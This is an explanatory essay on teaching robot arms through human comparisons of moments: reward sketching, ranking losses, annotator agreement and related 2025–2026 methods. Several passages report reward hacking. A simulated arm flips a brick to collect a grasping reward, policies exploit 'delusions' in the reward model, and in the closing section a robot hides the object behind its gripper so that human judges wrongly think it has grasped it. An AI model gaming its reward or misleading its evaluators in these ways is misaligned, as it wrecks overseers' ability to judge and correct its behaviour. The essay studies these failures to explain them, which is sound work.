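# Specifying robot tasks by comparing moments: what human comparisons of timesteps can and cannot express

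## Teaching a robot by asking which moment is closer to success

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total score. In robotics somebody has to supply that score, because no instrument measures how well most household or factory jobs are done. One family of methods gets it from human judgment. A person looks at two moments from the robot's recorded attempts and says which is closer to success, a neural network learns from many such answers to score any moment, and the robot trains on the network's scores. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a method of this kind to teach a robot arm to lift and stack objects (*A Framework for Data-Driven Robotics*, 2019). They expected it to fit some tasks badly, including walking.

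One of their tasks serves as the example throughout. A robot arm above a basket of three blocks, one red, one green and one blue, has to stack the green block on the red one. Cameras are mounted around the basket and on the arm's wrist. The robot records its images and sensor readings ten times a second, and makes a small movement each time. Each of these instants is a timestep, and the camera image taken then is a frame. An episode is a complete attempt, which here lasts 200 timesteps, or 20 seconds.

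The state is everything about the robot and the world at an instant that affects what happens next, whether or not a camera shows it. It includes how fast the green block is moving, how firmly the fingers grip it, and where the red block is when the gripper hides it from view. A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions. A reward function assigns a number to each timestep, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes the total.

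In working out the total, later reward usually counts for less. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, the robot maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number a little below 1. Take γ = 0.99 and a single reward of 1 for completing the stack. If that reward comes after 50 steps, or five seconds, it is worth about 0.61 at the start. After 150 steps it is worth about 0.22. So the arm does better by stacking sooner, even if nobody has said anything about speed.

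### Why the arm has no ready-made reward

A program learning to play a video game can use the game's score as its reward. In a simulated robot task, a line or two of code can check whether the green block is on the red one, because the simulator holds the exact coordinates of both. The real arm has only pixels and the readings from its own joints. According to *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), engineers have dealt with this by building a complete vision system to find the objects, writing task-specific rules of thumb for extracting the reward from pixels, or fitting sensors to every environment. The paper describes many of these solutions as "manual and tedious".

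The sensors can be unusual, and each new task may need its own. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, list thermal cameras for tracking liquids, motion capture for tracking objects, and accelerometers for detecting whether a door is open. They also point out that if a vision system computes the reward, the engineer has to build a separate program to locate objects, when avoiding that work is the appeal of learning directly from camera images.

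Even if the positions of the blocks are available at every timestep, someone still has to write a reward rule. The obvious rule (1 if the green block is on the red one, otherwise 0) is close to useless on its own. An untrained arm moves more or less at random and almost never stacks a block, so the robot rarely receives the reward it is supposed to learn from.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, worked through this problem with two Lego Duplo bricks and a simulated arm. With the all-or-nothing reward the arm learned nothing. When they added a reward for grasping the brick, it learned to grasp, slowly. A further reward for reaching the brick made the grasping come sooner, but the arm got no further than that. What finally worked had five parts:

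- 0.125 for having the fingertips near the first brick;
- 0.25 for having that brick at least 3 cm above the table;
- 1 for a finished stack;
- a term that rises smoothly to 0.125 as the fingers approach the brick;
- a term that rises smoothly from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approaches the place where it belongs.

Several earlier versions of the reward failed. One led the arm to grasp the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Under another, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In a third, the programmers had measured the brick's height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to collect the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. Popov and colleagues found that simpler rewards were enough if they started attempts partway through a successful one, but doing this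 on a real robot requires a human demonstrator or a policy that already works.

All this work was for two bricks in a simulator that reported their positions. The effort grows with the number of stages in a task, and for some goals it isn't clear what function of the robot's sensors to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A simple formula that roughly captures the aim often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. The problem has persisted as robots have improved. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes designing rewards by hand as work that grows with every task a general-purpose robot takes on.

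A person watching the arm can easily see whether the green block is on the red one. But a training run on a real robot passes through tens or hundreds of thousands of states, as Singh and colleagues note, which is too many for people to score. So people judge a small sample, and engineers train a neural network, called the reward model, to predict the reward function that those judgments imply. The trained model then scores all the other timesteps, including those from future attempts.

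### Four things to ask a person

The sample of judgments can take several forms, depending on what one asks for.

With "show me," the person gives a demonstration. For the stacking task, they steer the arm by remote control to the green block, close the fingers, lift the block, and set it down on the red one. An algorithm can then copy the movements, or it can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function that would explain them. Demonstrations carry a lot of information, but they take effort. Singh and colleagues call them a significant burden on the user, and most people find it unnatural to steer a robot arm by remote control or push it through the motion by hand. Cabi and colleagues observe that a policy that only copies a person cannot do better than that person. People can also recognise some behaviours that they cannot demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues give the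 example of robots with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one.

Answering "Did it succeed?" requires much less of the person, who looks at one image and says yes or no. The answer is yes if the green object is resting on the red one with the gripper open, and no if the gripper is still holding it a few centimetres above. Singh and colleagues trained a real arm this way to place books on a shelf and drape cloth over an object. They started with example images of success, then asked the user 25 to 75 yes-or-no questions in each training run, about the images their model rated most likely to show success. A robot in training drifts towards whatever its reward model overrates, so the model does the most damage when it mistakes one of these images for a success.

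A yes-or-no answer treats all failures alike. The gripper at the far side of the basket and the gripper holding green just above red both get a "no", although the second is nearly there. The model's estimated probability of success often rises as the robot nears the goal, which gives the robot some guidance. But that rise depends on how the network happens to generalise, because the yes-or-no labels don't rank one failure above another.

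In a timestep comparison, a person judges which of two moments is closer to success. For example, a frame with the green block held above the red one is closer than a frame with the open gripper beside the green block on the floor of the basket. The person could instead rate progress out of 100, but people find numbers hard to give, particularly when something goes wrong. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that drops a cup while moving it from a table to a shelf. It is difficult to say how much progress remains after the drop, but there is plainly less than just before it. Similarly, the arm may have lost a third of its progress with the green block, or nearly all of it, but the frame with green held above red is closer to success either way.

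People can also give many of these answers at once. In reward sketching, which Cabi and colleagues introduced, a person plays the video of an episode and draws a curve of progress over time. If the curve is higher at one timestep than at another, the person has judged the first to be closer to success. An episode of 200 timesteps contains 19,900 pairs, and a single curve orders every pair except ties.

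Timestep comparisons are still in use. Nie and colleagues combine comparisons around stalls, drops and recoveries with a cruder signal, the time elapsed in successful attempts. On three precise insertion tasks, their robots reached an average success rate of 60% after half an hour of training, 36.7 percentage points higher than robots rewarded only for finishing. This result comes from using both signals together, so we can't credit all of it to the comparisons.

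The last option is to ask "which of these two clips is better?" Here the person compares segments, short continuous pieces of an episode. In one clip the gripper lowers green steadily onto red; in the other it swings in from the side and knocks red over. The person picks the steady one. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, mostly with simulated robots and Atari games, and let people answer "equally good" or "can't compare" as well. They report that comparing clips is nearly as fast as comparing single states and that the answers are significantly more helpful. Singh and colleagues are less keen. They argue that comparing stretches of behaviour is often harder for people, especially early in training, when everything the robot does may be equally bad. (The two groups worked on different tasks and with different kinds of robot, so their experience doesn't settle which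 question is better in general.)

Liang and colleagues sort 114 recent methods in a similar way, by what each model's output indicates, such as whether the task is done, how far along it is, or which of two things is better. They warn that outputs that look the same can mean different things. A score of 0.6 might mean a 60% chance that the block is stacked, 60% progress toward stacking it, or only a higher rank than a score of 0.5.

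### The claim about which tasks fit

In the 2020 revision of their paper, Cabi and colleagues added that sketching suits tasks in which people can reliably compare two timesteps, which they consider true of typical object manipulation. They said sketching would be hard to use for tasks in which variable speed matters or the motion is cyclic, "as in walking". They also write in their conclusion that the method "is not universal".

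Their remark takes up only a few sentences, and they report no experiment that tests it. They trained their robots to lift, stack, pull up a cloth and insert a USB plug. These are all manipulation tasks, so the results give some support to the half of the claim about what fits, but they don't test the half about speed and walking. The claim reads as the considered opinion of people who had spent a long time watching annotators draw curves, which gives it some weight.

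The stated criterion, reliable comparison, also seems to combine three questions about whether a task fits, and these can have different answers.

To test whether people can judge which of two timesteps is closer to success, we can show the same pair to two people and see whether they choose the same one. They almost certainly will if the green block is in the gripper in one frame and on the floor of the basket in the other. If the gripper hides the block in both frames, they may disagree, even though one moment is closer to success. A better camera angle would fix that.

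Judging which moment is closer to success requires a consistent order. If B is closer to success than A, and C is closer than B, then C must be closer than A. Reaching, grasping, lifting and placing the green block satisfy this. In walking, each pose of a stride looks a little further on than the one before, but the stride ends in the pose it began with. That pose would have to be further on than itself, and changing the camera would not remove the contradiction.

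People may agree on every pair of moments, and their answers may be fully consistent, but the resulting order can still omit something that matters. Suppose the green block is fragile and has to come down slowly. A slow descent and a fast one pass through the same positions, so a person who compares frames by how close the green block is to its place on the red one will rank the two descents alike. A reward built on that ranking doesn't favor the slow descent, and with discounting it favors the fast one.

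## How reward sketching works and what it achieved

A learned reward can favour the slow descent of the fragile block only if someone draws the difference between the two descents, the training preserves it, and the reward model's input contains it. Cabi and colleagues describe their system from 2019 and 2020 in enough detail to examine each of these conditions.

Reward sketching works in a loop. An operator demonstrates the task, people sketch progress curves over some of the recordings, and engineers train a reward model on the curves. The reward model then scores all the robot's recordings, including those made for other tasks, and a learning algorithm trains a policy on the scored recordings. Running the new policy on the arm produces more recordings, and people sketch curves over some of those too.

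### Recording the robot and drawing the curves

For each new task, an operator first steers the arm by remote control, using a hand-held virtual-reality controller or a six-axis mouse, and records several successes and sometimes a few failures. Operators can also take over from a policy mid-attempt and then hand control back, which is useful for recording awkward situations. Most of the human-controlled recordings came from these takeovers, and only about 600 were full demonstrations of lifting or stacking the green block.

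About 15% of the human demonstrations ended in failure. A policy that copied the operators would copy the failures too, but a person sketching the reward for a failed demonstration can draw a curve that never reaches success.

Every recording goes into a database called NeverEnding Storage. It holds demonstrations, takeovers, good and bad attempts by earlier policies, and recordings from a script called random_watcher, which moves the gripper to random places and opens and closes it at random times. Under this script, the gripper mostly moves through empty space but occasionally pushes or picks up an object. The part of the database recorded with cloth and other deformable objects held about 36,500 episodes, or 191 hours of robot time. About 13,300 of those episodes, or 66 hours, were for the cloth-lifting task.

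The annotator sketches by moving a cursor along a box below the video. The video shows the frame at the cursor's position, and the height of the line at that point, from 0 to 1, records how far the task has progressed. The annotator can move back and forth through the video instead of labelling it frame by frame. A green band at the top of the box is reserved for success, and annotators were told to reach it at the timesteps where the goal had been achieved. Visitors to DeepMind's project page, *data driven robotics*, can try a version that shows the reward model's prediction for the same video below the sketch, which makes disagreements between the two easy to spot.

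A curve for stacking the green block on the red one might rise as the gripper approaches the green block, rise further as it grasps the block and carries it to the red one, and enter the green band once the green block is resting on the red one. It might drop sharply if the block slips. The same episode can have a separate curve for each task. If the arm only lifts the green block, the lifting curve ends in the green band and the stacking curve levels off somewhere in the middle.

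Cabi and colleagues say that one annotator can label hundreds of frames a minute. They collected sketches of 894 episodes for lifting, 1,201 for stacking and 585 for pulling up the cloth, and held back about a tenth of them to check the reward model. At 200 timesteps an episode, the stacking sketches cover about 240,000 timesteps, which would take about 13 hours to draw if we assume 300 frames a minute. The cloth sketches cover less than 2% of the 36,500 episodes with deformable objects, and the reward model had to score the rest.

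The choice of episodes matters because the reward model learns only from situations that somebody has sketched. The first sketches were of randomly chosen demonstrations. Later ones were mostly of attempts by trained policies, with an occasional demonstration or random_watcher episode. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) describes starting with demonstrations as common practice when annotation is scarce, because they contain the most informative behaviour. It also proposes adding the missing failures by labelling every timestep in the unsketched episodes as zero, which takes no human time but mislabels any successes in those episodes.

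### From a curve to a reward model

The obvious way to use a sketch is to train a network to reproduce its height at every timestep. Cabi and colleagues decided against this because of how people drew. Annotators largely agreed on which timesteps within an episode were better, but they used the scale differently. One person might put "green held above red" at 0.5 and another at 0.75, and a network trained to match both heights would get contradictory instructions for nearly identical images. (The paper reports "high agreement" on the order but gives no figure for it, which is a pity, as the method depends on it.)

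So they trained the reward model on the order of timesteps, taking both timesteps in each pair from the same episode. Pairs from different episodes would have brought back the problem of scale. If a generous annotator draws a grasp at 0.6 and a cautious one draws "held above red" at 0.5, comparing the two sketches wrongly ranks the grasp higher.

The training uses two hinge losses. A loss is a penalty that training tries to reduce, and a hinge loss falls to zero once the network satisfies a condition with some margin to spare. Write s(x) for the height of the sketch at frame x, and r(x) for the reward model's score, which also lies between 0 and 1. For two frames x and y from one episode, the ranking loss is

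max(0, r(x) − r(y) + 0.1) if s(y) − s(x) > 0.2, and 0 otherwise.

In words: if the person drew y more than 0.2 higher than x, the model should score y at least 0.1 higher than x.

Suppose that in frame x the open gripper is beside the green block on the floor of the basket, and the annotator has drawn 0.3. In frame y the gripper is holding green above red, and the annotator has drawn 0.7. The difference is 0.4, so the pair counts. The loss then depends on the model's scores:

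| Score for x (beside green) | Score for y (green above red) | Calculation | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 − 0.50 + 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 − 0.50 + 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 − 0.60 + 0.1 = −0.1 | 0 |

The model has the order wrong in the first row. In the second, the order is right but the scores are too close together. In the third, the model meets the condition, so this pair has no further effect on training, even though the scores of 0.4 and 0.6 don't match the sketched heights of 0.3 and 0.7.

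An order within each episode doesn't reveal whether any episode ended in success. The best moment of a failed attempt is still the best moment of that attempt. The second loss deals with this by using the green band, which begins at 0.85:

max(0, 0.9 − r(x)) if s(x) > 0.85

max(0, r(x) − 0.7) if s(x) < 0.85

The model should therefore score successful frames at 0.9 or more and all others at 0.7 or less. The total loss is the ranking loss plus ten times the success loss. Scoring green held above red at 0.75 adds 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the total loss, more than three times what the wrongly ordered pair in the table adds, so training pushes the model much harder to separate finished from unfinished frames than to sort the unfinished ones.

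In 2020 Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues presented *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* at a robotics conference, and the organisers published three unsigned reviews with it. One reviewer objected that the losses have too many adjustable numbers (six, counting the weight) and asked whether a plain pairwise ordering would be enough. The numbers do have a purpose. For example, the 0.2 threshold keeps the model from learning the small wobbles of an annotator's hand.

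But the threshold also brings back part of the scale problem. An annotator who uses a narrow range, drawing 0.40 for the gripper beside green and 0.55 for green above red, has ordered the two frames just as clearly as one who draws 0.3 and 0.7. But training ignores the narrower pair because the difference is only 0.15. The success loss also depends on the absolute height of the curve, so it works only if all annotators use the green band in the same way.

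The ranking loss takes each pair of frames from a single episode. In the fragile block example, the slow and fast descents normally occur in different episodes, so the loss never compares a frame from one with a frame from the other. Even an annotator who strongly prefers the slow descent cannot express that preference in the ranking.

The losses also constrain the order of the scores much more than the distances between them. Those distances affect what a robot learns when it is trained to maximise its total reward, so two reward models that satisfy every comparison could still train different behaviour.

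### What the reward model receives

The reward model is an image-recognition network that scores a single timestep from its camera images and the arm's own sensor readings. It has no recurrence, meaning it carries nothing over from earlier timesteps, so it would give the same images and readings the same score at the start of an episode as at the end.

Whether the reward model could detect speed depends partly on whether those sensor readings include joint velocities. Cabi and colleagues call the readings "proprioceptive features" (readings of the robot's own body) but don't list them. In a separate experiment, in which the arm inserted a USB plug, the reward model received only images from the wrist camera, so it had no velocity reading. Even joint velocities would not show the speed of a block that has slipped out of the gripper, or what the arm did ten seconds earlier.

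The annotator, meanwhile, sees the whole video. Suppose the gripper hits the red block on its way to the green one, and the annotator draws the rest of the curve a little lower to record this. A few seconds later, the frames look like those of a clean attempt, for which somebody has drawn a higher curve. The reward model can't give two scores to the same input, so at best it will learn a compromise between the two curves.

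The policy does have a memory that carries information from each timestep to the next, as does the value network, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from an action. The policy could therefore in principle estimate how fast the green block is descending and slow the arm. But training rewards slowing down only if the reward model scores the result of a slow descent higher.

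### Training on old recordings

The finished reward model scores every timestep in the part of the database used for training. An episode recorded while the arm was learning to lift the green object now has stacking scores too, and it is useful for stacking because both tasks require picking up that object. One set of sketches can therefore make many hours of old recordings usable for a new task.

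A reviewer of Cabi and colleagues' paper pointed out that people may be unable to sketch progress on a task if the episode comes from an unrelated one. For instance, it isn't clear what curve someone should draw for stacking blocks when the video shows the arm pulling up a cloth.

The policy then learns entirely from the recordings, without moving the arm, an approach called batch or offline reinforcement learning. The value network learns to predict the discounted total of the reward model's scores after each action, and the policy shifts towards the actions with the highest predictions. A quarter of each batch of training examples came from the target task and the rest from the whole database. Cabi and colleagues trained several policies in parallel, for 400,000 updates each, and tried the most promising on the real arm.

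### Delusions and how people corrected them

The early policies often behaved in ways that nobody wanted but that the reward model scored highly. Cabi and colleagues call these errors of the reward model "delusions" and attribute them to sketches that did not yet cover enough of the situations the arm could get into.

They don't describe a specific case, but suppose that in every sketched episode where green touched the top edge of red, the arm went on to complete the stack. The reward model might then give 0.9 to any frame with green against that edge. A policy trained on those scores could learn to press green against red and hold it there until time ran out, collecting nearly the full reward at every timestep.

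To correct a delusion, an annotator sketches a low reward curve for some of the episodes in which it appears. The engineers then retrain the reward model and use it to train a new policy. If the arm keeps failing in a certain situation, an operator can also steer it close to that situation and record more examples. Cabi and colleagues typically went through this cycle two or three times for each task, until they were satisfied with the reward model's predictions.

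For stacking, the paper shows a typical episode from each of three rounds of training. The first policy, trained on about 82% of the final dataset, picked up the green block and dropped it. The second, trained on about 94%, tried to put the green block on the red one. The third, trained on all the data, succeeded. The reward model improved as the dataset grew, so we can't tell how much of the progress came from removing delusions.

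One conference reviewer called this way of fixing delusions inefficient and ad hoc, and reasonably complained that the paper doesn't make clear how often people have to step in.

 Somebody has to be watching when a delusion shows up, and one that appears only in rare situations may go unnoticed.

New sketches also help only when the frames show what went wrong. The model can learn from a few sketches with low reward that a green block leaning against a red one isn't stacked, because the difference is visible in the image. But if the green block landed too hard and the frames afterwards look like those after a gentle landing, more sketching won't help.

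### How well the robots did

For lifting and stacking, Cabi and colleagues tested each policy under three conditions. The normal condition used plain rectangular green blocks, which were common in the training data, and large red objects near the centre of the basket. The hard condition used more varied objects and smaller red ones in more varied places. The unseen condition used green objects that had never appeared in training. Each condition had ten starting positions, which were the same for every policy, and a human operator judged whether each attempt succeeded.

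They also trained policies with one part of the system removed or replaced, while keeping the reward model fixed. The table gives success rates in the order normal / hard / unseen.

| Policy | Lifting green | Stacking green on red |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80% / 80% / 50% | 60% / 40% / 40% |
| Without random_watcher recordings | 80% / 70% / 20% | 50% / 30% / 30% |
| Only recordings of the target task | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% / 0% |
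| Value network that predicts only an average | 30% / 20% / 10% | 20% / 0% / 0% |

(In the full system the value network predicts a whole distribution of possible totals, where the simpler version in the last row predicts their average.)

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 44% to 97% for eight successes out of ten, and about 26% to 88% for six. So these results can't establish that lifting is easier than stacking under normal conditions, or that the hard objects made no difference to lifting.

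The largest differences are still large enough to trust. Over both tasks and all three conditions, the full system succeeded in 35 of 60 attempts, the version with the simpler value network in 8, and the policies trained only on recordings of their own task in 1. The evidence that the random_watcher recordings helped is weaker. Cabi and colleagues emphasise that these recordings added up to 30 percentage points, but that is three attempts out of ten, and the totals were 35 with them and 28 without. The policies trained without them did no better in any condition, which suggests the recordings helped, but chance could plausibly explain a gap of this size.

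The team trained several policies and evaluated the promising ones. A reviewer asked how many, since the paper doesn't give the number. The success rates are for selected policies, so a typical training run may well have done worse.

For the cloth task, the team ran 50 attempts from random starting positions, and 74% succeeded. The plausible range for the true success rate is roughly 60% to 85%, which is narrower than for the other offline tasks.

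In the USB experiment, the policy started from scratch, without the database of old recordings, and a person refined the reward model while the policy was learning. Each attempt lasted up to 15 seconds and began with the arm somewhere within a 6 cm cube, turned by up to 8.6 degrees in each direction. The team sketched 100 human demonstrations at the start, and the annotator added about 65 more sketches during training. The success rate, averaged over three repetitions of the whole experiment, passed 80% within eight hours. Three repetitions aren't many either, but they show that the result didn't depend on one lucky training run.

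In some cases the stacking policy also finished sooner than a human operator, though nobody had drawn a curve for speed. Cabi and colleagues don't explain the difference, but discounting would push a policy to finish sooner. The extra speed is useful with ordinary blocks but would be a problem with the fragile one.

Sketches were good enough to train a real arm on these tasks, but it's harder to say how much of the results is due to sketching, because the experiments in the table vary the recordings and the learning algorithm but not the reward model. They don't show how the robot would have done with yes-or-no labels, or with single pairs of frames instead of curves. One reviewer suggested getting the rewards from direct comparisons between timesteps, arguing that people aren't always good at assigning reward values.

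It is also unclear whether newcomers could draw the curves as consistently, or how quickly they could learn to. Cabi and colleagues describe their annotators as experts, and another reviewer criticised the paper for not saying how much practice the annotators and operators had had.

### Progress rewards in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems often get progress rewards with less drawing. Some learn from the order of frames in successful demonstrations, assuming that later frames are closer to success. Nie and colleagues make the same assumption but use their event annotations where it fails. Others use a vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text) to estimate how far the task has progressed.

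## When people can reliably say which moment is closer to success

According to Cabi and colleagues, sketching suits tasks in which people can compare two timesteps reliably. "Reliably" can mean at least three things. Agreement means that different people choose the same frame from the same pair. Consistency means that one person makes the same choice when shown the pair again a week later. Accuracy means that the chosen frame really is closer to success. Someone with a firm but mistaken idea of how a task works will give consistent but wrong answers, and the people they train will agree with them.

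Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs of frames and agree on 82. Their disagreements limit their average accuracy to 91%, because exactly one of them is right about each of the other 18 pairs. But their average could be as low as 9%, because they could both be wrong about all 82 pairs they agree on. Agreement alone therefore guarantees very little accuracy, and to estimate accuracy from it, we have to assume that annotators are usually right and make their mistakes independently. Two equally accurate annotators who agree on 82% of pairs are then each right about 90% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

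Accuracy also requires some fact to check the answer against. Success is fairly definite, since the green block is either resting on the red one or not. "Closer to success" is less definite, because it could mean fewer seconds of work left or a better chance of finishing. If the arm is holding the green block by a corner above the red one, it may be two seconds from finishing the stack but very likely to drop the block. If the block is still on the floor of the basket with the gripper squarely around it, the arm has more work left but a better chance of finishing. Two people could rank these frames differently without either making a mistake.

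### How far people agree

Many projects collect only one judgment per recording, so there is no second judgment to compare it with. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, describes the largest collection of this kind. In a simulated house, a person gave instructions to an AI-controlled character, such as to put a tissue roll on the bathtub. Raters moved back and forth through the recording and marked moments of progress (picking up the roll) and error (dropping it on the floor). They made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per five-minute episode.

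Training turns these marks into timestep comparisons. If only positive marks fall between two moments, the model should score the later moment higher, and if only negative marks do, it should score it lower. Training skips pairs with both kinds of mark. If there are no marks, it pulls the two scores together, so it treats not clicking as a judgment too. Abramson and colleagues kept both moments within one episode because free-form interactions with different rooms, tasks and conversations are hard to compare.

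On average 1.2 people rated each episode, so for most of the five million marks we don't know whether a second person would have agreed. Raters also had to use the same negative mark for clear mistakes and for anything irrelevant to the instruction, such as the character saying random words. Saying random words doesn't move the tissue roll further from the bathtub, but training treats the negative mark as a judgment that the later moment is worse.

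Nie and colleagues do give an agreement figure for *Event2Reward*, though it isn't for timestep comparisons. They started with 99,198 recordings of real robots and kept 72,592 of them, about two thirds of which were failures. Annotators neither compared frames nor drew curves. They looked for events in which progress stopped or went backwards, and for each one they marked its category, the interval in which it happened, and a reference moment to compare it with. If the robot recovered, they marked that moment too. The category then determines the comparisons, as these examples from the stacking task illustrate:

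| Event | What might happen | How the frames compare |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stall | The arm holds green still for a few seconds, then carries on | About level with the reference moment |
| Regression and recovery | Green slips out, and the arm picks it up again | Frames after the slip are lower than those before it and those after the recovery |
| No further progress | The arm hovers over green until the recording ends | No higher than the reference moment |
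| Unrecovered regression | Green slips out and stays on the floor | Frames after the slip are lower than those before it |

The rules concern the state of the task, not the arm's movement. A missed grasp doesn't count as a regression, because the arm wasn't holding the block. After a drop, the arm has recovered only once it is holding the block again, not when it starts moving. Nie and colleagues also discarded comparisons that the images didn't clearly support.

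A person and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, independently annotated each recording. They chose the same main category for 7,133 of 8,146 recordings (87.56%) from the RoboArena collection.

That figure measures agreement between a person and a machine. Ten people shared the work, with one person per recording, so it doesn't show how often two people would agree. It also measures agreement on the category of event, not on the order of two frames. Two annotators could agree that the green block slipped and stayed on the floor but mark the slip at times three seconds apart, and so order some of the frames in between differently. Or they could disagree about whether the arm recovered but agree that the frames just after the slip are worse than those just before it. About 90% of these recordings were failures, for which the protocol has only two categories, so annotators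 would often match even by guessing.

The follow-up checks are more informative. Third-party reviewers examined the 1,370 recordings in which the two annotations conflicted, timed an event differently by at least a tenth of the recording, or lacked necessary information. They sided with the person in 1,079 cases and with the machine in 230, revised both annotations in 47, and could not resolve 14. Auditors then checked 800 of the other 6,776 recordings and found that 26 needed correcting. If the unchecked recordings needed correcting at the same rate, reviewers would have corrected roughly 6% of all the human annotations. This is encouraging, but the reviewers watched the same videos as the annotators, so they could not have caught errors about anything the cameras missed.

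### Consistency, and leaving people less to decide

Researchers pay less attention to whether one person gives the same answer twice, although this would be easy to test by including some old recordings in a new batch. If someone reverses 10 out of 100 answers the second time, at least 5% of their answers over both rounds were wrong.

Reward sketching can also hide inconsistent judgments. A curve always puts its timesteps in a consistent order, so it can't show that an annotator, if asked about three pairs separately, would rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Single comparisons are slower to collect, but they can reveal that the annotator has no stable order in mind.

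Giving people fewer decisions to make can make their answers more uniform. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of annotating progress: scoring it directly, marking where each subtask ended, marking the time windows in which the robot worked badly or lost progress, and marking both subtask ends and windows. Twelve annotators worked on 100 recordings, and two more people reviewed each annotation.

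| What annotators provided | Share accepted without revision | Minutes of work per minute of video |
|---|---|---|
| Direct progress scores | 76% | 2.6 |
| Quality windows | 90% | 1.4 |
| Subtask boundaries | 96% | 1.1 |
| Boundaries and windows | 90% | 1.5 |

Reviewers accepted an annotation if it followed the protocol, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure whether annotations were factually right or whether another annotator would have produced the same ones. The 96% also partly reflects an easier task, since annotators only had to mark the end of each subtask. Those marks don't record failures within a subtask. Still, the time saved is substantial, and the low acceptance rate for direct scores is consistent with the complaint that people find it hard to put numbers on progress.

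A formula then turns the boundaries and windows into a progress curve. Cao and colleagues give the example of assembling a model airplane in nine subtasks, each of which counts for one ninth of the total. The robot has finished six subtasks when it drops a screw it is inserting. Progress falls back to 6/9 and stays there while the robot picks up a drill, carries it to the empty hole and puts it back. Progress rises again only when the robot starts to recover the screw.

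The annotator never has to decide how much progress the robot loses when it drops a screw. Anyone who marks the same boundaries and windows gets the same curve. The formula therefore removes one source of disagreement, but the curves may all be wrong in the same way. The robot loses all its progress on that subtask whether the screw lands beside the hole or rolls off the table, though the first is much easier to recover from.

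### Whether the answers are right

Researchers usually test the accuracy of people's answers indirectly, by training a robot on them and seeing whether it learns. Abramson and colleagues trained their characters partly by imitation and partly on a reward model built from raters' marks. In live sessions, people judged these characters successful 89% of the time, about 93% of the rate for human players in the same role. Characters trained by imitation alone did worse, so the marks contained useful information. We can't infer what share of the marks were correct, because training can succeed despite a fair number of errors.

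How many wrong answers are tolerable depends on how the answers are used. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, the labels for individual timesteps can come from sketches or from marking the goal states, and the reward model learns to reproduce them. Mistakes in the labels therefore carry over into the reward, and the robot may learn to do what was wrongly rewarded.

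*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) uses people's answers to guide where the robot explores and keeps them out of the reward entirely. A person sees an image of the goal and images of two states the robot has reached, then clicks the state that looks closer to the goal or an "I don't know" button. The answers train a network to estimate which of the states reached so far are nearest the goal. The robot returns to one of these, tries random actions from there, and records what happens.

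The policy learns from these recordings without human judgment. If a series of actions ends with the microwave open, the policy can use it as an example of how to open the microwave, whatever the robot was supposed to be doing. When people wrongly prefer some state, the robot wastes time exploring around it, but it receives no reward for being there.

To test this with ordinary people, the team recruited 109 unpaid volunteers in 13 countries from their collaborators' acquaintances. The simulated robot had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. The volunteers watched a video of a successful attempt and answered up to 30 questions, spending about four seconds on each. Their 2,678 answers trained the robot better than answers computed from a simple distance formula.

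The crowd's answers also gave better results than 1,670 answers from four annotators. Torne and colleagues take this as a sign that using a wider variety of people does no harm. That may be true, but the crowd supplied 60% more answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data.

In other simulated experiments, the team added errors to artificial answers. The robot took longer to learn the task but still learned it. This is good evidence that the method tolerates mistakes, but the experiments didn't measure how many mistakes people make. Random mistakes are also the easiest kind to deal with. If each person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of five people is right about 94% of the time. But if a misleading image leads all five to make the same mistake, their vote is no more accurate than one person's answer.

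### What makes people wrong

A robot produced such an image during the clip-comparison research by Christiano and colleagues. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences*, a 2017 post about that research, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to place its gripper between the camera and the object, and the people judging the clips rewarded it because it appeared to be holding the object.

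The trick works because a single camera image doesn't directly record depth. Everything along one line of sight appears at the same point in the image, so a gripper halfway between the camera and the object can cover the object just as a gripper closed around it would. People can often judge depth from shadows and relative sizes, but a simple simulated scene may offer few of these clues. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

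This problem differed from the delusions that Cabi and colleagues corrected with new sketches, where the annotators could see that the reward model was wrong. In this case the annotators themselves were wrong, so more of their answers would have confirmed the mistake, and they could all have agreed with one another. Training also made the error common, since a policy that is rewarded for misleading views will produce more of them. People who judge a robot's early, clumsy attempts correctly may therefore do much worse on the attempts it makes after training on their answers.

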